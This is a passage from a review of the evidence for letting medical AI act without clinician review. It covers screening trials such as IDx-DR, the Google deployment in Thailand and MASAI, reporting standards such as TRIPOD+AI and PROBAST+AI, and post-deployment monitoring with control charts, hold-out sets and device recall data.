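This evidence supported only narrow autonomy. The software either refers patients or clears them, and a specialist examines everyone it refers before any treatment. It also looks for only one disease, while a specialist might notice others. In the trial, it cleared six people with signs that can indicate glaucoma and 13 with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues note that the case for early detection is established for retinopathy but not for those diseases. For the same reason, an accuracy trial would prove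 less for a glaucoma detector.

The trial did not measure whether patients attended their specialist appointments or whether they kept their sight. Later evidence addresses part of this gap. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in which autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

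Google's system for the same disease had problems in clinics that were less well prepared. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics across Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). The system rejected photographs below a certain quality to stay accurate. Nurses were working fast and often in poor light, and it rejected more than a fifth of their images. IDx-DR had failed to give a result for only 4% of patients, but its trial allowed up to six attempts and drops to widen the pupil. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* also reports that slow networks delayed results and that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

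None of this would lower a sensitivity calculated only on usable images. A strict quality filter can even raise that sensitivity while leaving more patients without a result. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* reports that the team changed the protocol so that specialists would review the images the system could not grade.

The system proved accurate in Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. The system caught 91.4% of cases that threatened sight, while retina specialists caught 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both. The specialists checked every image, so the study did not test the system acting alone. It does suggest that their review was a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since a specialist with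 the power to cancel a referral could have cancelled some correct ones.

### Replacing one of two readers

Breast screening provides stronger evidence on reducing human review. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University. In the early results, radiologists did 44% less reading and 29% more cancers were found, according to Kohli (2026) in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*.

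Finding more cancers does not prove that women benefit, because some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), therefore compared rates of interval cancers, those that screening does not find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Among 105,934 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with the software and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, and sensitivity was significantly higher with the software than with standard reading, where it was 73.8%.

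Kohli presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. The rates correspond to only about 82 and 93 cancers, so the 95% confidence interval for their ratio runs from roughly 0.65 to 1.2. This rules out a large increase, as the trial was designed to do, but doesn't prove a decrease. A health service can fairly conclude that it may drop the second reader for low-risk mammograms. The trial doesn't show that it could also drop the first, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

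A trial can also test the action that follows from a score. In ScreenTrustMRI, software picked out women who had normal mammograms but a high risk of cancer. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. All these women had high scores, so the comparison shows that extra scans help the women the software selects, but it doesn't show whether the software selects them better than age or breast density would.

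### How many devices have such evidence

Trials like MASAI are rare. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, although their breakdown lists four as retrospective. Of the 34, twelve had posted results. Three had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function, while 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for such outcomes. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial.

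Makers brought most of these devices to market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing product, which usually requires no new trial. An earlier count, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found reports of six randomised trials across 691 devices.

The true number of trials is probably higher than 34. Abulibdeh and colleagues took the registrations from links in the FDA's summaries, some of which they could not open, and a summary written at clearance is unlikely to include a trial that began afterwards. Makers may also have unpublished studies. But even if the search missed nine out of ten trials, about three-quarters of the devices would still have none. Some devices have little need for a trial that measures deaths, such as software that only sharpens scans. The count also doesn't separate autonomous devices from those that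 assist a clinician, so we can't tell from it whether makers tested the autonomous ones more thoroughly.

Most published trials are favourable. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found positive main results in 70 of the 86 trials they reviewed. That share may be inflated if trials with positive results are more likely to be published. Deng and colleagues add that most of the 86 trials took place at a single centre and measured diagnostic performance.

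### Trials of software that keeps changing

Many developers object that trials are too slow for software that changes every month. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want far more trials, concede that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. The first safety results from the MASAI trial appeared in 2023, and its interval-cancer results appeared in 2026. Trial size is also a problem. If ten of every 1,000 patients would otherwise die of sepsis and model A's alerts prevent one of those deaths, a trial would need nearly 150,000 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

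Accuracy trials are much quicker. The IDx-DR trial enrolled 900 patients in seven months. When IDx-DR's makers paired a new version with a cheaper handheld camera, they ran another preregistered study at eight sites from March to November 2023 (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*). *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies of a competing system, with over 1,200 patients in all. Where research has already shown that acting on the prediction helps patients, trials of this length are quick enough to repeat for each major version, but not for monthly updates.

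An outcome trial can be smaller if it compares only the patients a model flags, since the model cannot affect the others. Model A could run for everyone, with each alert randomly shown to staff or hidden. If five in 100 flagged patients die when the alert is hidden and four when staff see it, the trial needs about 6,700 flagged patients in each arm. That would take about 135,000 admissions in total, instead of nearly 300,000. But nurses who see some alerts may watch all their patients more closely, which would reduce the difference between the arms. The Penda trial avoided most of this problem by randomising clinicians. For clinicians without AI Consult, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown, so the researchers could compare similar visits in both groups.

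In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital eventually gets the system, but in random order. If six hospitals start two months apart, researchers can spend most of a year comparing those that have the system with those still waiting for it. An epidemic during the trial would affect both groups, so researchers are less likely to mistake its effects for those of the system. An update to the system during the trial is harder to handle, because hospitals already using it would contribute results from two versions.

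Trials inside routine care can enrol many patients because those patients would be attending anyway. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that in November 2026 England launched a trial of AI in its breast screening programme, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million. That is about £14 a woman. Recruitment has begun, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a minimum of 2,000 patients for outcome trials. At MASAI's rates, that many patients would produce about three interval cancers, far too few to compare two ways of reading mammograms.

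A more radical answer is to let the software change during the trial. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) summarises a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to update models under the trial's own rules, with continuous monitoring. Such a trial tests a way of maintaining software, so it suits products built on language models that suppliers keep replacing. However, good average results can hide a harmful update. Each new version would still need its own retrospective test and a period of silent running before it could affect any patient's care.

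The objection is weakest where a developer wants to remove human review. The developer can freeze one version for the length of the trial, as IDx did, and clinicians can keep using the system and reviewing its output in the meantime. The delay then mainly takes up clinicians' time. Where there are too few clinicians to do the review, patients also go without screening or treatment during the delay. A quick accuracy trial of a narrow task with a proven treatment is most useful in those places.

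## Reporting standards and what they can establish

A regulator can apply a threshold only to figures that someone has disclosed. In the Utah pilot, 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed had safety concerns, but the total number reviewed was not disclosed, so nobody can say whether the pilot would have met a limit of 3%. It would have if physicians had reviewed 500 renewals (2.6%), but not if they had reviewed 300 (4.3%). The IDx-DR team did disclose how many patients had no grade, so readers could work out the lowest sensitivity the software could have had.

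Reporting standards are checklists of what researchers should disclose about a study. They don't set passing scores, and a study that follows a standard closely can still be a poor guide to how a system will perform.

### Which standard serves which question

The main standard for prediction models is TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis). Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, replaced the 2015 version with 27 items that cover both regression and machine learning. They chose the items through two rounds of surveys, with 170 and 200 respondents, and a final meeting, so the items reflect what experts agree readers need. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, extended the standard to language models. Their preprint, *The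 TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, has 19 main items, grouped into modules for different study designs and tasks.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging a study once it is written. It has 34 questions, 16 about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. Three further standards apply once a system starts to affect care.

| Question | Standard | What it covers |
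|---|---|---|
| How did researchers build or test the model? | TRIPOD+AI | Data, missing values, performance |
| How did they test a language model? | TRIPOD-LLM | Similar matters, with items that depend on the task |
| Is the reported performance trustworthy, and does it apply here? | PROBAST+AI | Choice of patients, predictors, outcome and analysis |
| Was the system safe and usable when clinicians first tried it? | DECIDE-AI | Safety, human factors, preparation for larger trials |
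| What do the researchers plan to do in a trial? | SPIRIT-AI | The system, the workflow, the handling of inputs and outputs |
| What happened in the trial? | CONSORT-AI | How people worked with the software, the skills they needed, its errors |

DECIDE-AI reflects a consensus among 151 experts, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. It covers decision support, in which a person acts on the system's output, so developers of autonomous systems would have to adapt its questions about users to apply to supervisors. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends recording, even before a model's accuracy is established, how clinicians review, override or follow its advice. This record helps regulators because each override marks a case in which the system, acting alone, would have done something different from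 the clinician.

### An invented abstract

Six TRIPOD+AI disclosures matter most when data may be early or unrepresentative. The following abstract is invented, but each of its omissions is common.

> **Deep learning for sepsis.** Sepsis is a common cause of death in hospital, and early antibiotics save lives. We developed a neural network to predict sepsis from electronic health records. We included 12,400 adults with complete data. In held-out patients, the network had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 92%, and it performed well in all groups. It is accurate enough to order antibiotics without waiting for a doctor.

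| Disclosure | In the abstract | What a reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Source and dates of the data | "Electronic health records" | Which hospitals, and whether the records are from last year or from the first months of an epidemic |
| Who was excluded | "Adults with complete data" | How many patients had incomplete data, and how they differed from the rest |
| Missing data | Nothing beyond the exclusion | What the network does on a ward when a test result is missing |
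| Performance in subgroups | "Performed well in all groups" | Which groups, and how many patients were in each |
| Calibration | Nothing | Whether about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have sepsis |
| Access to the model | Nothing | Whether anyone else can test it |

Some of these gaps are excusable because TRIPOD+AI has a separate 13-item list for abstracts, which leaves dates, missing data, subgroups and access for the full paper to report. But the list does include the number of patients with the outcome, and omitting that number is serious here. If 8% of the patients had sepsis, a program that never raised an alert would also have an accuracy of 92%. The abstract also lacks confidence intervals and a definition of sepsis, even though the choice of definition substantially changed the revised Epic model's AUC.

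### A full report of a weak study

Suppose the full paper reports everything the standards ask for. The records come from one university hospital, which admitted 31,000 adults between March and August 2020. The researchers excluded 18,600 because they were missing at least one test result, usually lactate. Of the remaining 12,400, 992 (8%) had sepsis. The test set was a random fifth of these patients, 198 of them with sepsis, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.91 to 0.95. The smallest subgroup had eight patients with sepsis, and the network caught seven, a sensitivity of 88% with an interval from 47% to almost 100%. The calibration plot looks good, and the code is online.

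This paper would score close to full marks for reporting, but it would be a poor basis for letting the network start antibiotics automatically. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are already worried about a patient, so the study mostly covers those patients and underrepresents the rest. The random test set comes from the same hospital and months, and it has the same gap. The narrow interval around the AUC accounts only for chance. If the network needs complete data, it would have given no prediction for 60% of the adults the hospital admitted.

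PROBAST+AI is designed to catch faults of this kind. Two of its questions are whether the exclusions left a representative dataset and whether the researchers handled missing data appropriately. An assessor would answer no to both. The assessor then rates the risk of bias as low, high or unclear and, separately, whether the study applies to the intended use. A rural hospital would have reason for concern about applicability even if the analysis had been faultless.

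Moons and colleagues also separate the quality of a model's development from the risk of bias in its testing. A careful test of a badly built model can have a low risk of bias, so readers can trust the finding that the model performs badly. A careless test can overstate the performance of even a well-built model.

The opposite case, a sound study with a poor report, is harder to recognise. When a paper lacks the necessary information, the PROBAST+AI verdict is "unclear". *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review, did not apply the full tool because the results would mostly have reflected missing information rather than any demonstrated bias. A reviewer of published papers may have to stop at "unclear", but a regulator can ask the developer for the missing information and withhold permission until the developer provides it.

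A regulator has to make the calibration result itself a condition of autonomy, because a study could comply with TRIPOD+AI without reporting it. Researchers can satisfy several items by disclosing that they did not do something, for example by stating that they had no protocol. They must list the performance measures they used, but if they used only the AUC, they could list only the AUC.

### What researchers disclose in practice

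*Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* (Hameed, Dwyer-Hemmings and colleagues, 2025) scored 140 regression models from three leading radiology journals against the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. The median paper met 57% of the applicable items. Only 27 papers (19%) explained how they handled missing data, and 24 (17%) offered a worked example, calculator or scoring rule to help others use the model. None of the 140 papers tested an existing model on new patients.

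Reporting scores vary by field. Machine-learning models for COVID-19 averaged 28% in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, while the median for spinal cord injury models was 74% in *Machine Learning–Based Prognostic Models for Functional Outcomes in Spinal Cord Injury*. Reviewers have used different versions of the checklist and different scoring rules, so these figures can't reliably rank the fields. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a common scoring system that should make later comparisons fairer.

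Studies often omit calibration. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* covered 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care. Of these, 64 reported an AUC or its equivalent, but only 38 reported calibration and three reported a prospective evaluation.

The gap is much wider for foundation models. For *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to 1 August 2026 and mapped 705 studies that adapted such models to medical images. They confirmed independent external validation in 173 studies (24.5%) and found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in ten (1.4%). They rated the strength of evidence as moderate in 655 studies, low in 50 and high in none.

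Phuntsho and colleagues warn that researchers may have run an analysis without reporting it. Calibration also matters less in the 330 studies that tested segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour and need not estimate anyone's risk. But 356 studies involved classification or diagnosis, and even if all ten studies with calibration or uncertainty results were among them, they would make up under 3%. A regulator that required both external validation and calibration would have at most ten of the 705 studies to consider.

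Among studies that compared ways of adapting the same model, 30% of those formally published and 27% of those available only as preprints included an externally validated comparison. Journals do not seem to have selected strongly for external validation.

### Too many checklists and too little enforcement

Researchers face a growing number of reporting standards. *Ethical, legal, and social issues (ELSI) and reporting guidelines of AI research* lists eight for medical AI that appeared between May 2020 and May 2023, including three for diagnostic accuracy studies. TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-LLM came later, and *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* describes one being prepared for qualitative research that uses language models. Defenders of these standards can argue that most serve different kinds of study, and that TRIPOD+AI reduced the number by covering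 regression and machine learning in one list. A regulator can avoid much of the problem by naming one standard for each kind of evidence it wants.

Weak enforcement is a more serious criticism. Singh (2025), in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, compared 214 abstracts on AI in orthopaedics from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI with 308 from the 18 months after. The share with confidence intervals was 19% before and 17% after. One abstract gave a registration number before, and three did after. None of the 522 abstracts met all four criteria that Singh checked. One person did all the scoring. Many of the later studies must have been under way before the standard existed, so it may yet have an effect, but publishing it produced no quick improvement.

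Journal recommendations have also had little effect. *European Radiology* recommended TRIPOD to its authors, but Hameed and colleagues found that 4 of its 96 papers in their review cited it. *Radiology* did not mention TRIPOD, and 2 of its 42 papers cited it, about the same share. Hameed and colleagues want journals to make the checklist compulsory, as the *British Journal of Radiology* does. But completing the checklist does not guarantee good reporting. The only one of the 140 papers to include a completed checklist met 52% of the items, below the median.

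A regulator has more power than a journal because a developer cannot take a refused application to a rival regulator in the same country. A regulator can also verify disclosures, which no checklist can do. In their review of cancer models, Collins and colleagues recommend documenting where data came from and who handled them, partly to guard against fabrication. They also note that nobody has to register a study of a machine-learning prediction model in advance. Without registration, a developer can test a model at five hospitals and publish only the best two results.

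### Secret models and unknown training data

Companies often treat their models as trade secrets. TRIPOD+AI allows for this by letting developers provide a formula, code or a programming interface. With an interface, outsiders can submit patients' data and receive predictions without seeing the formula, which is enough to measure performance but may not be enough to explain a failure. For example, researchers could suspect that the first Epic sepsis model relied on antibiotic orders only because they knew its predictors. A company could disclose its predictors to a regulator in confidence. Secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding the dates of the test data, the number of exclusions or the results for women, because none of these would help a competitor copy the model.

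General-purpose language models pose a harder problem, because the hospital or researcher testing one usually doesn't know what was in its training data. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out that such models learn from vast amounts of openly available text, which may include the test cases. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research*, Bürger, Besouw and colleagues (2026) count open information about training data as part of transparency. But when they surveyed participants before a workshop of 29 researchers, the participants most often chose putting principles such as transparency into practice as the main challenge.

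Researchers often omit even what they know. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* found eight studies, none of which published its prompts in full. Prompts are the instructions given to the model, and changing them can change its answers, so nobody can repeat these studies exactly.

A hospital can partly make up for not knowing what a model was trained on. It can test a fixed version of the model on patients treated after that version's release, whose records cannot have been in the training text. It can also run each case several times and report how often the answers differ. Neither step would identify the groups that the training data under-represented, so the hospital would have to test the model on each group separately, with enough patients in each. If the supplier discloses the make-up of the training data, for instance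 in a file supplied with the model, the hospital at least knows which groups to test first.

### Conditions of autonomy and matters of judgement

A disclosure can serve as a condition of autonomy if any competent developer could supply it and an outsider could check it. Only part of each of the six disclosures applied to the invented abstract meets this test.

| Disclosure | Possible condition | What still takes judgement |
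|---|---|---|
| Source and dates | The developer names every test site and the first and last dates | Whether those patients resemble the ones the system will serve |
| Exclusions | The developer counts everyone left out and gives the reasons | Whether the exclusions made the task easier |
| Missing data | The developer reports how much was missing and fixes a rule for missing results in live use | Whether that rule is safe |
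| Subgroups | The developer reports results with confidence intervals for groups chosen in advance | Which groups to choose, and how large a difference is tolerable |
| Calibration | The developer provides a calibration plot from outside the training source | How much error is tolerable, given the treatment that follows |
| Access | Independent testers can run the exact version that will act | How much the public should be able to see |

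A registered protocol could also be a condition, since it takes little effort and an outsider can compare it with the results. The calibration condition applies only where the system's output is a risk estimate. For a system that answers in words, such as a chatbot that renews prescriptions, the nearest equivalent is an error rate, reported with the number of cases reviewed.

Other items can only inform a judgement. They include the reasons for choosing a type of model, the involvement of patients and the researchers' own interpretation of their results. A PROBAST+AI rating can also only inform a judgement, because assessors have to weigh the answers and a single "no" does not automatically make the risk of bias high. A regulator could require an independent assessment with written reasons and then decide for itself how much a high-risk rating matters.

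The hypothetical sepsis study shows why both columns are needed. Its developers could meet every condition except a calibration plot from another hospital and a registered protocol. If they supplied both, the study would still exclude 18,600 patients, and someone would still have to decide whether software tested without them should treat patients who have no lactate result.

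## Monitoring a system after deployment

Even a complete study report covers only patients on whom the system was tested before anyone relied on it. Monitoring continues the measurement once the system is in use, with rules for when to correct, restrict or stop it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA.

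### What a hospital can watch

| What to watch | In a sepsis alert | When results arrive | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients without a lactate result | The same day | A sign that comes to mean something else while its values look normal |
| Outputs | Alerts per 100 patients | The same day | Whether the alerts are right |
| Overrides | Share of alerts that clinicians reject | Within days | Errors that clinicians accept |
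| Outcomes | Cases of sepsis compared with predicted risk | After days or months | Cases that treatment prevented or nobody diagnosed |

Dolin and colleagues want separate statistical tests for changed data and for worse performance, because either can occur without the other. If a hospital opens a maternity ward, the average age of its patients falls, but the model may still rank them as accurately as before.

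Override rates are hard to interpret because they also depend on how tired the staff are. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes an early warning score that produced 175,357 alerts in 12 months at two Duke University hospitals. Nurses ignored 86% of them. When nurses ignore that many alerts, the fact that they ignored a particular one is hardly evidence that it was wrong.

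Hospitals and regulators also depend on people reporting problems, as Michigan's nurses did in April 2020, but such reports are patchy. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) searched the FDA's database of adverse events and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. Makers had recalled 43 of the devices, 22 of which appeared in neither source. The search used the names of makers and devices, so it may have missed some reports.

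### How long a doubling of errors goes unnoticed

Suppose software renews prescriptions for 100 patients a day and makes a serious error in 1% of cases. A clinician reviews ten of the 100, chosen at random, after the renewals have gone out. Then the error rate doubles to 2%. The usual formula for the number of reviewed cases needed to detect this is

n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

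where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The answer is about 790 cases. The clinician would raise the alarm on finding 13 or more errors among them, where about eight would be normal. At ten reviews a day this takes 79 days, and the software makes about 80 extra errors in that time.

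| Cases reviewed each day | Days to detect the doubling | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79 | about 80 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 16 | 16 |
| 100 | 8 | 8 |

The number of extra errors before detection depends on the share of cases reviewed. If the software began handling 1,000 renewals a day and the clinician still reviewed ten, detection would still take 79 days, but patients would suffer about 790 extra errors. A smaller deterioration can also do more total harm because it takes longer to find. At the original volume, a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 2,830 reviews, or 283 days, to detect and causes about 140 extra errors. Reviewers also miss some errors, which delays detection. If they overlook one in five, detecting the doubling takes about 990 reviews instead of 790.

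The formula applies to a single test at the end. A hospital that repeated the test every morning would risk a false alarm each time, and would probably have one within months. Control charts, a method from factory quality control, have limits that allow for repeated testing.

### A control chart for calibration

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, adapted one such chart, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), to clinical prediction models. The simplest version subtracts each patient's predicted risk from their outcome (1 or 0) and sums these differences over every run of consecutive patients that ends with the latest one. The chart value is the largest of these sums, ignoring sign.

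| Patient | Predicted risk | Sepsis | Adds | Chart value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1% | No | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 25% | Yes | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.45 |

After the fifth patient, the run with the largest total is patients 3 to 5 (0.75 − 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.45). The amounts added for each patient roughly cancel out while the model is well calibrated, but produce a growing total if it starts to underestimate risk. Because a run can start at any patient, a long good record can't offset a recent failure.

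The hospital sets the alarm limit by simulation, drawing random outcomes for its patients as if every predicted risk were correct. It repeats this 1,000 times and finds the value that only 100 of the simulated histories exceed. The chance of a false alarm over the whole period is then 10%. For 2,000 patients with the same mix of risks as model A's, the limit is about 21. Halving the chance of a false alarm to 5% raises the limit only to about 23.

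If every patient's true risk rises by half, 7.5% develop sepsis while the model still predicts 5%. The total then grows by 2.5 for every 100 patients and typically reaches 21 after about 840. A hospital with 100 admissions a week would get the alarm after about two months. The full method of Feng and colleagues also estimates how well calibrated the model was at the start and lets the limit change over time.

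The researchers tested the chart on records from the University of California, San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained the model on patients from January 2018 to May 2019, froze it, and ran the chart from mid-December 2019 with a 20% chance of a false alarm. The chart value began to climb in May 2020 and crossed the limit late that year, about half a year after the apparent start of the problem. The researchers named three possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and infection had affected many patients' general health.

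An alarm of this kind does not identify the cause, and Feng and colleagues want a dedicated quality team to investigate and choose the correction. The team can first check whether every input still reaches the model. It can then recalibrate the model if it still ranks patients well, or retrain it if it doesn't. Meanwhile, if the system has been acting alone, a clinician can go back to approving each case.

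Frequent retraining may prevent the alarm. When the researchers retrained the nausea model after every ten patients, its AUC recovered from 0.59 to 0.63 and the chart showed no loss of calibration. They used 40% of the patients for retraining and the other 60% for monitoring, since a model's own training data can't provide a fair check.

### Why monitoring gets harder once a model works

A model whose alerts prevent illness appears to overestimate risk, as it does in temporal validation, and this can set off the chart's alarm. Suppose staff prevent 15 of the 25 sepsis cases expected in model A's high group among every 1,000 patients. The chart then drifts by 15 per 1,000 patients and passes the limit of 21 after about 1,400 patients.

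Prevention can also hide a real fault. If the high group's untreated risk rises from 25% to 40% and staff still prevent 15 cases, 25 patients develop sepsis, as the model predicted. The chart stays level even though the model seriously underestimates the risk of the sickest patients. A level chart may therefore mean that the model is accurate and changes nothing, which is the case van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed, or that a large rise in risk and a large effect of prevention have cancelled out.

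Retraining on data distorted by a model's use passes the distortion on to the next model. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this for models that predict kidney injury and death in intensive care (*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, 2023). They used data from 130,000 admissions at two US institutions and simulated three situations: retraining a model that was already in use, building a new model after another had been in use, and running two models at once (OR Manager, *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings*, 2023). Models could impair both their own performance and that of other models (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). For example, when clinicians use a model's predictions to prevent kidney injury, they change the records from which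 a model that predicts death will learn. The size of the effect in a real hospital depends on how often clinicians act on the predictions and how well the treatment works, both of which have to be assumed in a simulation. The researchers recommend keeping track of which patients a model's predictions have affected (Mount Sinai, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*).

With such a record, a hospital could run the chart only on patients who got no extra treatment. Feng and colleagues show that this is valid if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. It is also valid if doctors use other information to decide, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns that patients who received a score but no treatment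 are not an adequate natural comparison group, but it addresses the different task of updating a model. A constant bias cancels out when a hospital looks for a change in risk, but it remains in any model the hospital trains on those patients.

Neither condition helps if there are almost no untreated patients to watch. Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians who trusted a model so much that they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model's errors grew mainly among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with less trusting clinicians. Software that automatically treats every patient above a threshold leaves no untreated patients above it.

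Autonomy also removes the human judgements that monitoring uses as labels. A clinician who approves all 100 renewals a day gives the hospital 100 second opinions on the software's decisions. Once the software acts alone, the hospital has to arrange and pay for any reviews it wants. If it reviews ten renewals a day instead of 100, detecting a doubling of errors takes 79 days instead of 8.

### Hold-out patients and random audits

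One remedy is a hold-out set, a group of patients who receive care without the model's scores. Their outcomes show what the risk would be under ordinary care, so a hospital can safely retrain the model on that data. If the hospital chooses these patients at random, it can also compare them with everyone else to see whether the model helps.

In an earlier example, model A's alerts prevented one death per 1,000 patients. At that rate, a hospital that withheld alerts from 5% of 20,000 patients would expect one death that the alerts would have prevented. In return, it would get data on about 50 cases of sepsis, enough to estimate the ratio of observed to predicted cases only to within about 30%.

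In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) weigh the harm of withholding risk scores for patients in a hold-out set, using two real cases. SPARRA, a Scottish model, estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year, and family doctors can see the scores. Withholding a score would probably cause only slight harm that is slow to appear, so they think a hold-out set could be defensible. They reject a hold-out set for the Epic sepsis model, with or without consent, because the danger is immediate and the patients are too ill to consent freely. They acknowledge that the need for accurate scores tends to be greatest where withholding them is most dangerous.

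Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a model retrained on them may be less accurate. Holding out whole hospitals gives everyone in a hospital the same care but creates what Chislett and colleagues call postcode lotteries. A randomised trial is usually justified by real doubt about which treatment is better, and that doubt is absent when a hospital already knows its model helps. Chislett and colleagues reply that the benefit will not last if the model can't be updated safely, so the choice is between a known loss for a few patients now and a growing loss for everyone later. That argument is reasonable for SPARRA, but the patients who are held out would make a large sacrifice.

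For software that makes decisions alone, a hold-out patient could see a clinician instead. This would mainly take up the clinician's time, unless the software makes better decisions than the clinician would, in which case the patient could also be worse off.

Clinicians can audit a random sample of completed cases without withholding treatment from anyone. This estimates the error rate across all cases, including those where the software's confidence was high. Reviewers should judge each case before seeing the software's answer, to avoid automation bias. An audit often finds an error too late to help the patient, and reviewers who only read records will miss anything the records omit. Audits also can't show how patients would have fared without treatment, so they don't fully replace hold-out sets.

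### Hospital surveys and device recalls

Many hospitals don't do even basic checks on their predictive models. A 2025 study led by Paige Nong used survey responses from 2,425 US hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota. About 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, Healthcare Dive reports. Hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were more likely to test. The survey dates from 2023, and a hospital could be counted as testing after a single check. Responsibility for monitoring is also often unclear, which is the subject of the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. The study notes that even new laboratory hardware can make predictions fail, and the staff who install it may not know that a model depends on it.

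Recalls of AI medical devices suggest that the first year after clearance needs the closest monitoring. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Of the recalls, 79 (43%) came within 12 months of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. Some of this concentration arises because a device cleared a year before the study ended could only have had an early recall. A survival analysis that allows for this still shows the risk falling, from about 3.4% of devices in the first year to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

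Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In Ren and colleagues' raw figures, 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one, and the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Recalls are a crude measure of how well models perform, though. Of Ren's 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware, and the most common problems concerned how people used the device. Lee and colleagues also could not count faults that a maker fixed through a software update without labelling the update a recall.

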